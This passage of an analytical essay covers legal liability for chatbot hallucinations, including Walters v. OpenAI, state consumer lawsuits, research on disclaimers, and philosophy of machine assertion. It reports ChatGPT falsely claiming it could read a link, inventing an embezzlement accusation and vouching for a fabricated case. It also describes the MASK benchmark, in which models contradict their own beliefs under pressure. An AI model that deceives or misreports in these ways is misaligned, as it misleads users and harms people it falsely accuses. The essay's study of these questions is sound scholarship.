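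The eight American states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 rely on consumer protection laws of this kind. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) lists them as Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and then abused that trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026). OpenAI says that it has built strong protections for young users and that no system can be perfect.

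Iowa's attorney general accused OpenAI of "lying to Iowans" by claiming that ChatGPT was safe. People at OpenAI wrote the company's safety claims, so this accusation avoids much of the difficulty with hallucinations. A state can compare those claims with how the product behaved, without deciding who asserted each false answer.

Florida had combined the two approaches in June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation among the lawsuit's ten counts, and reports that the state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Such penalties may change how a company behaves, but they usually go to the state, so an injured reader may still need to bring their own claim.

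### The cancelled order and the poisonous mushroom

For Sentence A, "Firm X settled a fraud case with the state", the adviser view mainly helps the reader. Suppose the purchasing manager's company would have paid Firm X $40,000 but pays another supplier $46,000 because of the sentence. If the manager's company subscribes to the business-information service, it has a good claim under section 552 for the extra $6,000, because the service supplies information to guide business decisions and knows that its subscribers use it to choose suppliers. The company would still have to prove that the service was careless, for instance by showing that it never checked whether its system confused firms with similar names.

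The claim is weaker if the manager works for a different company and got the answer from a subscriber. The service would owe that company a duty only if the service had meant to guide the company or knew that the subscriber meant to pass the answer on. Ultramares lost for a similar reason.

Firm X itself did not rely on the sentence, so it can't sue for negligent misrepresentation. English law has made an exception for some people when the careless information is about them. In Spring v Guardian Assurance (1994), the House of Lords allowed a man to sue in negligence over a damaging and inaccurate reference from a company he had worked for. But that duty arose from their working relationship, and Firm X may never have dealt with the service.

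Sentence B, "This mushroom is safe to eat", fits section 311, which covers physical harm and does not require a business transaction. If the person who asked serves the mushrooms to friends, the friends may have a claim too, because the answer foreseeably put them in danger. The carelessness could be a failure to check the information or the way the system presented it, such as answering confidently from a blurred photograph.

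The company would reply that it owes readers no more than the publisher of the mushroom guide did. As with product liability, that would be harder to argue for a mushroom-identification app than for a general chatbot. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports the taskforce's view that strict product liability in England does not usually cover software on its own, so the negligence claim would matter more there.

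The injured person would have the strongest case if the chatbot belonged to a grocer and the sentence described mushrooms the grocer was selling. In an American state that follows section 402B, a customer who justifiably relied on that public description would not have to prove that the grocer was careless.

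## The view that a warned reader must check

A reader who sues over careless advice usually has to show that relying on it was reasonable. OpenAI and Google use a similar but broader defence, arguing that because they warn users the output may be wrong, no reasonable person takes it as established fact. If they are right, this defeats claims by the people the output describes as well as by readers, because a statement that nobody takes as fact can hardly damage a reputation.

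### The case for the defence

The same words can mean different things in different settings, and defamation law allows for this. In the 1980s the preacher Jerry Falwell sued Hustler magazine over a mock advertisement that portrayed him as a drunk who had committed incest. As AEI recounts, the jury rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would have taken the joke as fact.

Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* reports a similar argument from OpenAI, which suggested that ChatGPT's "probabilistic" output can never really count as fact. This seems too strong. Readers see the finished sentence, not the probabilities behind it, and a chatbot usually makes a false accusation of embezzlement in the same plain prose it uses for true statements.

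A better argument is that the reader can check with less effort than the company. The reader knows whether an answer will be used in a pub quiz or to end a contract, which the company doesn't, and so can check only the answers that matter. The reader may also have the relevant document to hand. An expert for OpenAI said that the company could not feasibly monitor the accuracy of each answer as the system writes it, and that trying would destroy much of the system's usefulness.

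People already use other fallible sources, such as Wikipedia, on these terms. The law has sometimes respected such arrangements. For example, Heller's bank escaped liability because it had headed its letter "without responsibility". A company that is candid about its product's limits also seems to deserve better treatment than one that hides them.

### What happened in Walters v. OpenAI

This defence's best-known success was in Georgia. Frederick Riehl edited AmmoLand.com, a gun-rights website, and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued Bob Ferguson, the attorney general of Washington state. Riehl had a press release about the lawsuit and a copy of the complaint, the document that begins a case. He wanted ChatGPT to summarise the complaint.

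Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then started a new conversation and gave it only a link. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not retrieve documents. Riehl entered the link again, and ChatGPT produced a summary of a different lawsuit, about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. When he asked whether it could read the link, it said yes and identified the treasurer as Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights commentator. Walters, a friend of Riehl's, had never been the foundation's treasurer, and the foundation had not sued him.

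OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) lists the warnings Riehl had received. He had twice accepted terms of use stating that output might not accurately reflect real people, places or facts, the second time on the day of the conversation. A notice at sign-up or login also warned of incorrect information, and a similar warning stayed on the screen below the text box. When he asked for news reports about the case, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021. Riehl had used ChatGPT for months and had seen it give answers he called "flat-out fictional".

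The two sides disagreed about what Riehl had believed. OpenAI cited his testimony that he saw immediately that the summary did not match the complaint. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) cited other parts of the same testimony, in which Riehl called the output "very convincing" and said he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters". He also testified that he had not believed ChatGPT's statement that it lacked internet access, because its later answers convinced him otherwise.

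Riehl searched for news of the accusation and found none. He looked up the case number ChatGPT had given him, which belonged to an unrelated case. Finally he called Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, who told him the story was made up. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), Riehl knew within an hour and a half that the summary was false, and he never published it. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts again but could not reproduce the error.

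### The three grounds of the decision

Walters sued for defamation in June 2023. In January 2024, the Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let the case continue without giving reasons. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI, ruling for the company without a trial. She gave three grounds.

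The first concerned meaning. A statement is defamatory under Georgia law only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Riehl had seen the warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and had just learned that it couldn't open the link. Cason concluded that a reasonable reader in his position would not have believed the accusation "without attempting to verify it". She also found that Riehl himself had not believed it.

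This is the weakest part of the decision. Someone who tries to verify an accusation has taken it as a factual claim, whereas nobody tried to verify the Falwell parody because nobody took it as fact. Riehl's checking shows that he was unsure whether the claim was true, not that he thought ChatGPT wasn't stating facts. Walters's lawyers had noted in an earlier brief, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, that Riehl did exactly what OpenAI calls responsible use. It would be odd to treat his checking as proof that ChatGPT had made no accusation.

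The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. He had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a system known to invent facts. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, since any developer operating a language model would then have to pay for the model's mistakes, however careful the developer had been.

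Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, and so had to prove actual malice. His lawyers argued that OpenAI must know it is spreading falsehoods, because it constantly warns people that its answers may be false. She required evidence that someone at OpenAI had known that this particular output would probably be false, and there was none.

The third ground was damages. Walters admitted at his deposition that the output had not harmed him and that he was not claiming compensation for actual harm. Georgia law presumes damage when a statement accuses someone of a crime, but his admission rebutted the presumption. He could not recover punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. His lawyers said a correction would have been pointless because Riehl already knew the truth.

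### How much the decision settles

The outcome seems right, mainly because of the third ground. One man read the accusation, checked it and rejected it the same day. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that such a weak case offers only limited lessons. Goldman points out that if OpenAI's warnings are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is little left to litigate in such cases. He is also uneasy about judging OpenAI by industry standards, because a company of its size largely sets them and smaller developers may struggle to meet them.

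AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) is more favorable, arguing that the ruling encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to verify what chatbots tell them. The point about journalists is sound, but the one about developers depends on which ground other courts adopt. If a company is protected because it took care, it has a reason to improve its system. If a warning is enough to deprive a statement of defamatory meaning, the company can win without showing any care, and a warning costs much less than a better model.

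Nataly Tedone, a lawyer at the London firm Vardags, reconsidered the case on Inforrm, a media-law blog, in July 2026. Tedone thinks the result is hard to dispute on its facts, and that a similar English claim might fail because a statement to one disbelieving reader would rarely cause serious harm. But as people trust AI systems more, it will be harder to argue that a reasonable user doesn't take their answers as fact.

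Some arithmetic supports Tedone's point. Suppose a system is right 99 times in 100 and checking an answer takes five minutes. A reader who checks everything will spend more than eight hours on average for each error found. Few reasonable people would do that for ordinary questions, and it makes less sense as the system improves. A company can't easily advertise rising accuracy and also insist that everyone keep checking as if the answers were unreliable.

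### A warning the subject never accepted

Terms of use are a contract between the company and its user, so they can't take away the rights of a third person such as Walters, who had agreed to nothing. The heading on Heller's letter protected the bank from the agency that received it, but it would not have stopped Easipower from suing if the letter had falsely called Easipower a fraud.

A warning can still matter indirectly to the subject of a false statement, by changing what readers understand or believe. Courts in defamation cases have usually doubted this when the warning is general. In Lewis v Daily Telegraph (1964), Lord Devlin said a speaker cannot escape liability by introducing a libel with words such as "it is rumoured that". Walters's lawyers similarly compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits a story may not be true and then tells it anyway.

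Georgia's courts had reached a similar conclusion about fiction. In Smith v. Stewart (2008), a woman claimed that a novel defamed her through a character who was recognisably her. The Court of Appeals held that the label "novel" was not decisive, because the test was whether readers could reasonably take the damaging passages as describing real events. A chatbot's notice seems weaker than that label, because users learn from it only that some unidentified part of what they read may be wrong, while a novel's readers know that the author made up most of the story.

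A warning may fail to protect the subject of a statement even if the reader takes it seriously. Sentence A was "Firm X settled a fraud case with the state". Suppose the purchasing manager who reads it can buy from another supplier for $6,000 more, and expects dealing with a fraudulent firm to cost $20,000. Switching makes sense if the chance that the sentence is true exceeds 30%. A manager who discounts the answer heavily because of the warning, and puts the chance at only 50%, will still cancel the order, so Firm X loses the sale.

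### What other courts have done with warnings

Munich Regional Court I took a very different view when it ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, holding that casual readers need not check the links. Anyone who had read all the linked pages could have seen that they did not support the accusations, but the court did not make the publishers' protection depend on readers doing so.

That seems the better approach for search summaries. Riehl chose to use a chatbot and kept pressing it after it had declined, whereas someone who types a shop's name into Google may get an AI Overview without asking for one. A summary is also meant to save people from reading the pages beneath it. The links may not help much, since Oumi found that they often fail to support even a correct overview.

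When the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over false accusations by its AI tools, Google relied on Walters to argue that its warnings prevented any reasonable person from relying on the output. Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case in July (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Starbuck's complaint did not mention any warnings, and the judge had no way to tell which notice Google had shown to which users, how prominent it was or what it said. Google can raise the point again once there is evidence.

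Adams also distinguished Walters on the law. Cason had decided that case after the parties exchanged evidence, and had relied partly on what Riehl believed. Delaware does not require a plaintiff to prove that any recipient believed the statement. Adams added that two people had allegedly approached Starbuck about what Google's AI had told them, which suggested they had not dismissed it. The ruling shows that a company may not be able to end a case early just by pointing to a notice, though Adams ruled only on the allegations and did not find that Google had defamed anyone.

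Courts have also sometimes refused to let a warning defeat a reader's claim. The tribunal in Moffatt v. Air Canada saw no reason for a customer to check one part of the airline's website against another. An older English case, Smith v Eric S Bush (1990), is even closer. A surveyor inspecting a modest house for a mortgage lender missed that a chimney had lost its support. The buyer relied on the report, which disclaimed responsibility, and the chimney later collapsed. The House of Lords held that the disclaimer was unreasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. The surveyor knew that buyers of cheaper houses usually relied on such reports, and most could not easily afford a second survey.

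Heller's letter predated that Act. A notice might therefore protect an English company less well than Heller's protected the bank if the company gives personal advice to people who can't realistically get it elsewhere.

### What experiments show about warnings

The companies' argument assumes that warnings change how people treat answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the experiments and finds that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies studied. It also finds that most experiments measure whether people follow an answer, while few directly measure whether people became suspicious of it or tried to check it.

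*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) provides the best evidence in the companies' favour. The study randomly assigned each of 400 American crowdworkers to one of four forms of advice from the model GPT-4o. Participants answered two logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of objects in two pictures, first alone and then with the advice. The advice was bad about half the time, and one group's ended with a reminder to verify it.

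On the logic questions, the reminder helped people tell good advice from bad. The figures cover cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 66% | 71% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.17 | 1.62 |

The improvement in the ratio was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the estimates did not improve significantly. Even on the logic questions, people who had just read the reminder followed wrong advice 44% of the time. Bo and colleagues also suspect that the effect would fade as people got used to seeing the same words, and most people see these notices repeatedly.

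*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested a familiar notice more directly. Medical students used ChatGPT's advice to work out diagnoses, with or without the warning quoted in the title. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the warning made no significant difference to whether the students took the advice. The same review describes an experiment by Spearing and others in which a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general, but a specific piece of AI-written misinformation influenced them as much as before. This matters in court because a user may sincerely agree that chatbots make mistakes and still believe a particular false statement.

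Part of the reason may be the way chatbots write. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People who saw the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect how confident the model was, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

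Training does not solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group got sound suggestions, and the other got suggestions with deliberate, serious errors. The group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial did not compare warned with unwarned doctors, so it can't measure the effect of a notice. But these physicians had far more preparation than a short notice gives, and the errors still misled some of them.

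Making the notice more prominent may not help much. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, collected 378 ratings from 52 people who read short passages with no disclaimer, a small one, a bold one or a banner. Placement made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. Some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. This is weak evidence from a small and highly educated sample. Participants also rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 for the bold version, so their answers may not have measured influence well.

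Help that is more specific than a general notice looks promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources, and caught more errors when they knew where a system tended to fail. This weakens the defence for companies that use only a general notice. If a developer can tell that its system has low confidence in a particular accusation, the developer could flag it or leave it out.

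### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Courts already expect lawyers to check what AI systems tell them. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), two New York lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and had received the answer that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the decisions after others failed to find them.

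Courts elsewhere have responded similarly. In Zhang v Chen (2024), a judge in British Columbia ordered a lawyer to pay costs personally and review her files after she cited invented cases in a dispute over children. In Ko v Li (2025), an Ontario judge required a lawyer to explain why the court should not hold her in contempt. England's High Court warned in 2025 that lawyers who cite fake authorities risk contempt proceedings. Blanchard and colleagues observe that courts have treated such citations as failures by professionals to check their work, not as excusable errors by a tool.

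Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of legal cases involving hallucinated material, which listed 1,434 cases worldwide on 14 May 2026. That total suggests that the prospect of public embarrassment and a fine does not reliably make people check. The total can't be used to work out how often lawyers submit such material, because nobody knows how many filings AI has helped to write, and the database also covers people who represent themselves.

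The strict rule makes sense for lawyers. They sign what they file, they have the training and databases to look up a case in minutes, and judges and opponents rely on them to have done so. A journalist who prints an accusation from a chatbot is in a similar position, because the journalist's readers may never have seen the warning.

These rulings, however, decide what a lawyer owes a court. The developer is not a party, so they don't establish that it owes nothing. A lawyer can be at fault for failing to check, and a developer can also be at fault for building a system that presents cases it has made up as real.

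### When the defence works

The defence is strongest when one experienced reader gets a specific warning, has the means to check, and does not act on the answer. The Walters case had nearly all of these features. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the document, and that warning is much more useful than a reminder that it can make mistakes.

The view that a warned reader must check is weaker when many casual readers see the answer, when checking takes a lot of time or money, or when the company promotes the system as a reliable source. It is weaker still once someone has told the company about a particular falsehood. The company then knows something its readers do not, and a general reminder to be careful is a poor substitute for fixing the error.

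If the purchasing manager's company sued the business-information service over Sentence A, the outcome would depend on what the service had promised. If the service marked the statement as unverified and linked to the newspaper report, the manager could have seen in a minute that the report named a different firm. A court might well find it unreasonable not to look. If the service sold its answers as checked information, a warning in its terms of use should count for much less. The manager may also never have seen the warning, because a user at another company forwarded the answer and could easily have copied only the text.

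The defence is weak against Firm X. The firm accepted no terms, and the cancelled order is evidence that a reader took the sentence seriously enough to act on it. The service would do better to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

The defence is stronger for Sentence B, "This mushroom is safe to eat". Most adults know that some wild mushrooms are deadly, and eating one only because a chatbot said it was safe is a serious risk. In many American states a jury can therefore divide responsibility between the person who ate the mushroom and the company. If the injuries cost $200,000 and the jury put 40% of the fault on the eater, he or she would recover $120,000, though in some states a claimant who is mostly to blame gets nothing. Dividing responsibility is usually fairer than treating a general notice as a complete defence, because the company also chose to let its system give a confident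 answer to a question on which a mistake can kill.

English law limits the defence further, because the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from using a notice to exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence. The company could still argue that the warning was part of taking reasonable care, and would have a better case if the system had told the person not to eat any wild mushroom without showing it to an expert. Friends who ate the mushrooms at dinner are in a stronger position than the person who asked, because they saw no warning and may not have known that a chatbot was involved.

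## Whether a machine's sentence is an assertion, and whose

To assert something is to present it as true and become answerable for it. People say many sentences without doing this. An actor who cries on stage that the king is dead is not asserting it, and neither is a technician who says that Paris is the capital of France to test a microphone.

Two arguments from the lawsuits depend on whether anyone asserts anything when an AI system answers a question. OpenAI suggested that ChatGPT's output can never really count as fact, which would make most sense if nobody asserts it. Ashley MacIsaac's lawyers compared an AI Overview to a Google spokesperson, a comparison that works only if Google asserts the overview's contents. Some philosophers also consider whether the machine itself makes the assertion.

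### What a speaker has to do

Philosophers have three main accounts of assertion. Suppose a chatbot produces the false sentence "Firm X settled a fraud case with the state" (Sentence A). Its status as an assertion is different under each account.

The first comes from Paul Grice, who explained communication through the speaker's intentions. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) sets out his conditions. The speaker must intend the hearer to form a belief, intend the hearer to recognise that intention, and intend the recognition to be part of the reason for the belief. Someone who leaves a rival's handkerchief at a murder scene to mislead the police meets only the first condition. The plan fails if the police recognise the intention, so the culprit misleads them without telling them anything.

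Sentence A probably fails Grice's test. It is doubtful that the chatbot has intentions, and nobody at the company had any intention about Firm X. One could relax the test to count a general intention. A person who installs a fire alarm wants people to believe there is a fire whenever it rings, and this intention covers false alarms too. A company that wants users to believe its chatbot's answers has a similar intention, though one that covers a vast range of messages instead of a single message. Williams and Bayne also point out that Grice's conditions may be too demanding even for ordinary adult conversation, so failing them is not conclusive.

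The second account treats assertion as a rule-governed activity, like chess. Timothy Williamson proposed that people must assert only what they know. Other philosophers prefer a weaker rule requiring truth, belief or good evidence. Someone who breaks the rule, such as a gossip who presents a guess as fact, still makes an assertion, but an improper one.

Sentence A is false, so it can't satisfy a rule that requires knowledge or truth. But only something bound by a rule can break it, which is why a pigeon that knocks over a chess piece hasn't cheated. This account leaves open what would bind a chatbot to the rule. Some philosophers think a speaker must understand or accept the rule, while others think people must be able to penalise the speaker for breaking it.

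On Robert Brandom's account, someone who asserts a claim commits to defending it if challenged and entitles others to rely on it. On the surface, Sentence A does best here. If the purchasing manager asks for evidence, the chatbot will usually offer some or withdraw the claim, as ChatGPT did when Volokh asked for more detail about a professor's supposed plagiarism.

But the chatbot's commitment is hard to enforce. In a new conversation it may say the opposite without any sign that it has changed its position, and it loses nothing if its reasons turn out to be bad. The company could honour a commitment, since it can issue corrections and pay compensation, but it usually denies in its terms of use that it made one.

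### The case that nobody asserts it

Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit offers one way to explain how a sentence could be fluent even though no one behind it cares whether it is true. According to a passage quoted in Language Log's post *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a liar misrepresents the facts or their own beliefs, while a bullshitter misrepresents what they are trying to do. The post takes its title from a 2024 paper in which the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply Frankfurt's idea to chatbots.

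Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit is speech produced with indifference to its truth, but without any attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. Hard bullshit includes that attempt. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because either it has no intentions, and so doesn't intend to tell the truth, or it has intentions, which they think would be to produce convincing text rather than accurate text.

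"ChatGPT is bullshit" is more tentative about whether ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, which requires something like an intention to mislead. It argues that ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, and that if a function can count as an intention, ChatGPT tries to pass itself off as someone with something to say. The paper also objects to the word "hallucination", partly because it lets a company blame a malfunctioning model instead of taking responsibility for what the model produces.

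This account explains well why a chatbot's false sentences look like its true ones, since the same process produces both. But indifference to truth is too broad a criterion on its own, because a rock does not care about truth either. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like speech. The distinction is fair, but text can look like speech without having a speaker, and Frankfurt's bullshitter is a speaker.

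The other weakness concerns training. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, distinguish between models that have only learned to predict text and models that developers have also trained to be correct or to stick to their sources. They think models of the second kind may have a "descriptive function", meaning that their sentences are supposed to describe the world. A thermometer has this kind of function even though it does not care about the temperature.

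Kalai and colleagues' work on scoring suggests that developers can train a model either to guess or to withhold an answer when it is uncertain. The term "soft bullshit" therefore fits some systems better than others, depending partly on their developers' choices.

Another way to defend the "nobody" answer is to treat a chatbot as an instrument. A nurse who reads 37°C on a thermometer learns the patient's temperature without anyone telling them. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, proposes a more elaborate version, in which a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but users make believe that the chatbot is a character who says meaningful things. They can still learn about the world by doing so, much as someone can learn from a model.

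Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's view leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, although chatbots seem much closer to having human linguistic abilities. The view also seems a poor description of the purchasing manager who cancels Firm X's order. Mallory can reply that make-believe can guide real decisions, but the manager would surely deny playing a game.

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where people accept responsibility for them. A nurse can trust a thermometer without anyone vouching for that particular reading, because manufacturers test thermometers and accept responsibility for their accuracy. When a chatbot company promotes its system as a source of information but disclaims every answer, it is much less clear what a reader is entitled to believe.

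### The case that the machine asserts it

Williams and Bayne give three reasons for taking this answer seriously. Being informative seems to be part of a chatbot's function, and people keep using chatbots largely because the answers are right often enough. Chatbots also seem to use sentences for different purposes, since a user who asks for a short story does not complain that it never happened but does complain when an answer to a factual question is false. Finally, chatbots behave much like people who assert things, in that they give reasons, mostly avoid contradicting themselves, and take back claims that users show to be wrong.

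Butlin and Viebahn accept that some models may have a descriptive function but deny that current systems make assertions. They argue that an entity can assert something only if the people it deals with can sanction it. Williams and Bayne explain that, for this to be possible, people must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker.

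Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the last condition with a thermometer that has a feedback button. If enough people report inaccurate readings, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds to their reports, but it hardly seems to assert anything or suffer a penalty. They think some chatbots are in a similar position, because developers use human ratings to adjust them. A loss of credibility could be bad for a chatbot only if the chatbot had interests. To have interests, they suggest, it would probably need to be conscious or care about something, and they see little reason to think that current systems are conscious or care about anything.

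This is a strong objection to treating chatbots as full members of a practice built on trust and blame, but it is less clear that every assertion requires such interests. Williams and Bayne observe that losing credibility is not bad for young children in any robust sense either. Yet a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about their day seems to do something very like asserting.

They propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions", which are to assertions roughly what toddling is to walking. A chatbot may partly understand some words and be partly sensitive to correction without fully meeting any of the usual conditions for assertion. The self-cleaning thermometer has far fewer of these features, since it cannot explain its readings or switch from reporting to storytelling. The philosophers Mitchell Green and Jan Michel reject such degrees and maintain that a speech act either happens or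 doesn't. The comparison with children makes the graded view more attractive, because it is hard to believe that a child's babble becomes assertion at a single moment.

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller's idea of "quasi-testimony" does not require the machine to have beliefs or interests. People must have designed the machine to produce output that resembles testimony, and the output must conform to a standard similar to the one for human testimony in the same setting. Freiman and Miller count station announcements and the date stamps on photographs as quasi-testimony. The idea seems useful for describing machines that work, but it fits hallucinations awkwardly. If conforming to the standard means being accurate, the idea excludes the false sentences that cause the trouble.

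In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr is more willing to hold the machine responsible. Löhr argues that people need words such as "promise" and "apologise" to describe conversations with chatbots, and that these words imply obligations to a particular person. On this view, either chatbots do not really speak, or we need a broader idea of responsibility that includes them. Löhr prefers the broader idea.

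That might help a user make sense of a conversation, but it would not help Firm X. A chatbot has no money and cannot be sued, and the tribunal in Moffatt rejected the suggestion that a chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Even if the machine does assert Sentence A, someone else still has to pay for the cancelled order, and their liability has to rest on something other than the machine's assertion.

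### Falsehoods that contradict the model's other answers

If a model had nothing like beliefs, it could not lie. Some research suggests that models do have something like beliefs, and that their statements can contradict those beliefs under pressure.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models on about 1,500 examples. It defined a model's belief as the factual answer the model gives consistently when nothing is pushing it to deceive, and a lie as a statement that contradicts this belief and is intended to make someone accept the statement as true.

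For each example, the researchers gave the model a prompt that created a reason to say something false, such as a request for a press statement. Separately, they asked it about the same fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if the answer was a simple yes or no. If the neutral answers agreed with each other but the statement under pressure contradicted them, they counted the statement as a lie. If the neutral answers were inconsistent, they recorded that the model had no belief and did not count a lie.

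Ren and colleagues list lying rates for ten models, ranging from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. The rate for GPT-4o was 44.5%. They then gave GPT-4o a follow-up prompt meant to remove the pressure and asked whether each of its statements had been true. Its replies agreed with their classification in 83.6% of cases.

These ten models came out in 2024 and early 2025, so the rates don't describe the systems people use now. The more lasting result is that giving a model more knowledge does not by itself stop it from contradicting that knowledge. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60).

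There is also evidence from inside the models. Williams and Bayne describe an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of activity in two Llama models that tracked whether statements were true. Shifting the activity in one direction made the models treat false statements as true, and shifting it the other way had the opposite effect. Other researchers warn against calling such patterns beliefs too quickly, but the patterns seem to function partly as beliefs do.

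These findings weaken the premise that there is no liar, though less than the headline rates suggest. Suppose someone asks the chatbot in ten new conversations whether Firm X has ever settled a fraud case. There are three main possibilities.

- It consistently says no. Sentence A then contradicts its other answers, and something like a lie may have occurred.
- Its answers vary, as DeepSeek-V3's did when Kalai asked for his birthday. It then has no settled belief to contradict.
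- It consistently says yes. Sentence A is then more like an honest mistake.

Hallucinations about obscure people and firms probably tend to be of the last two kinds, because the model never learned the fact. Contradicting its usual answer does not prove that a model is lying, since it may have just read a misleading web page. Ren and colleagues built an intention to deceive into the situations they wrote, rather than checking for one in each case.

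The pressure in those situations also came from people. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six types of prompt. In one, private instructions give the model the true facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. A shop that instructed its chatbot this way would be lying through it, even if the chatbot itself were not lying.

Another type of test checks whether a model stands by a falsehood it generated earlier, and its results are harder to explain away. In Mata v. Avianca, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real, and it said yes. If it would have consistently said no in a fresh conversation, "mistake" would no longer describe that answer well. Nobody appears to have wanted the falsehood, so such a contradiction would be stronger evidence against the claim that no one lied than any falsehood a user requested.

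### What ordinary people say about lying machines

Philosophers' definitions may differ from what people mean when they say that a machine lied. *Can a robot lie?* (Kneer 2021) reports a preregistered experiment in which 399 participants read about a human or a robot that said something deceptive. They then judged whether the speaker had lied, intended to deceive, and actually deceived anyone, and how much blame it deserved. Participants were broadly as willing to say that the robot had lied as that the human had, and they attributed deceptive intentions and blame to both to a similar extent.

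A later study gave each of 498 people one of three stories about a deceptive robot. According to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, one robot lied about the outside world, another concealed something it could do, and the third gave the impression of an ability or inner state it lacked. Participants considered concealment the most deceptive and approved of it least. In *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, Brewer Gillham (2024) reports that people accepted a robot's lie about the outside world when it spared someone pain, but not a lie about the robot's own capabilities. They also tended to blame others, such as developers, for the deceptions they found unacceptable.

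These results suggest that many people don't reserve the word "lie" for humans, and that blaming a machine does not stop people from blaming its makers. But both studies used stories about deception. Sentence A involves no apparent plan to deceive, so people who would call Kneer's robot a liar might still call Sentence A a mistake. Everyday judgements also don't settle what a machine is, since people will say that a car "refuses" to start.

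The experiments are more relevant to how readers interpret a chatbot's words. If people readily treat a machine as a speaker that can mislead them, it is harder to argue that a reasonable reader would see its answers as just strings of probable words.

### The case that the company asserts it

The philosopher Philip Nickel developed this answer in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* in 2013, before chatbots ran on large language models. His example, as Williams and Bayne retell it, is a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to a shop to buy flour. The girl speaks, but responsibility for what she says traces back to her father. Nickel argued that ultimate responsibility for a machine's words similarly lies with people or companies, or with nobody.

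In proxy assertion, one party, the principal, makes an assertion through another's words. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* explains how this works for human spokespeople. The principal authorises someone to speak on its behalf, and the audience must understand the arrangement and know who the spokesperson is. The spokesperson's words then commit the principal as if it had spoken in person, even if it is asleep at the time. On Ludwig's account, when a presidential spokesperson knowingly passes on the president's lie, the president has lied and the spokesperson has not.

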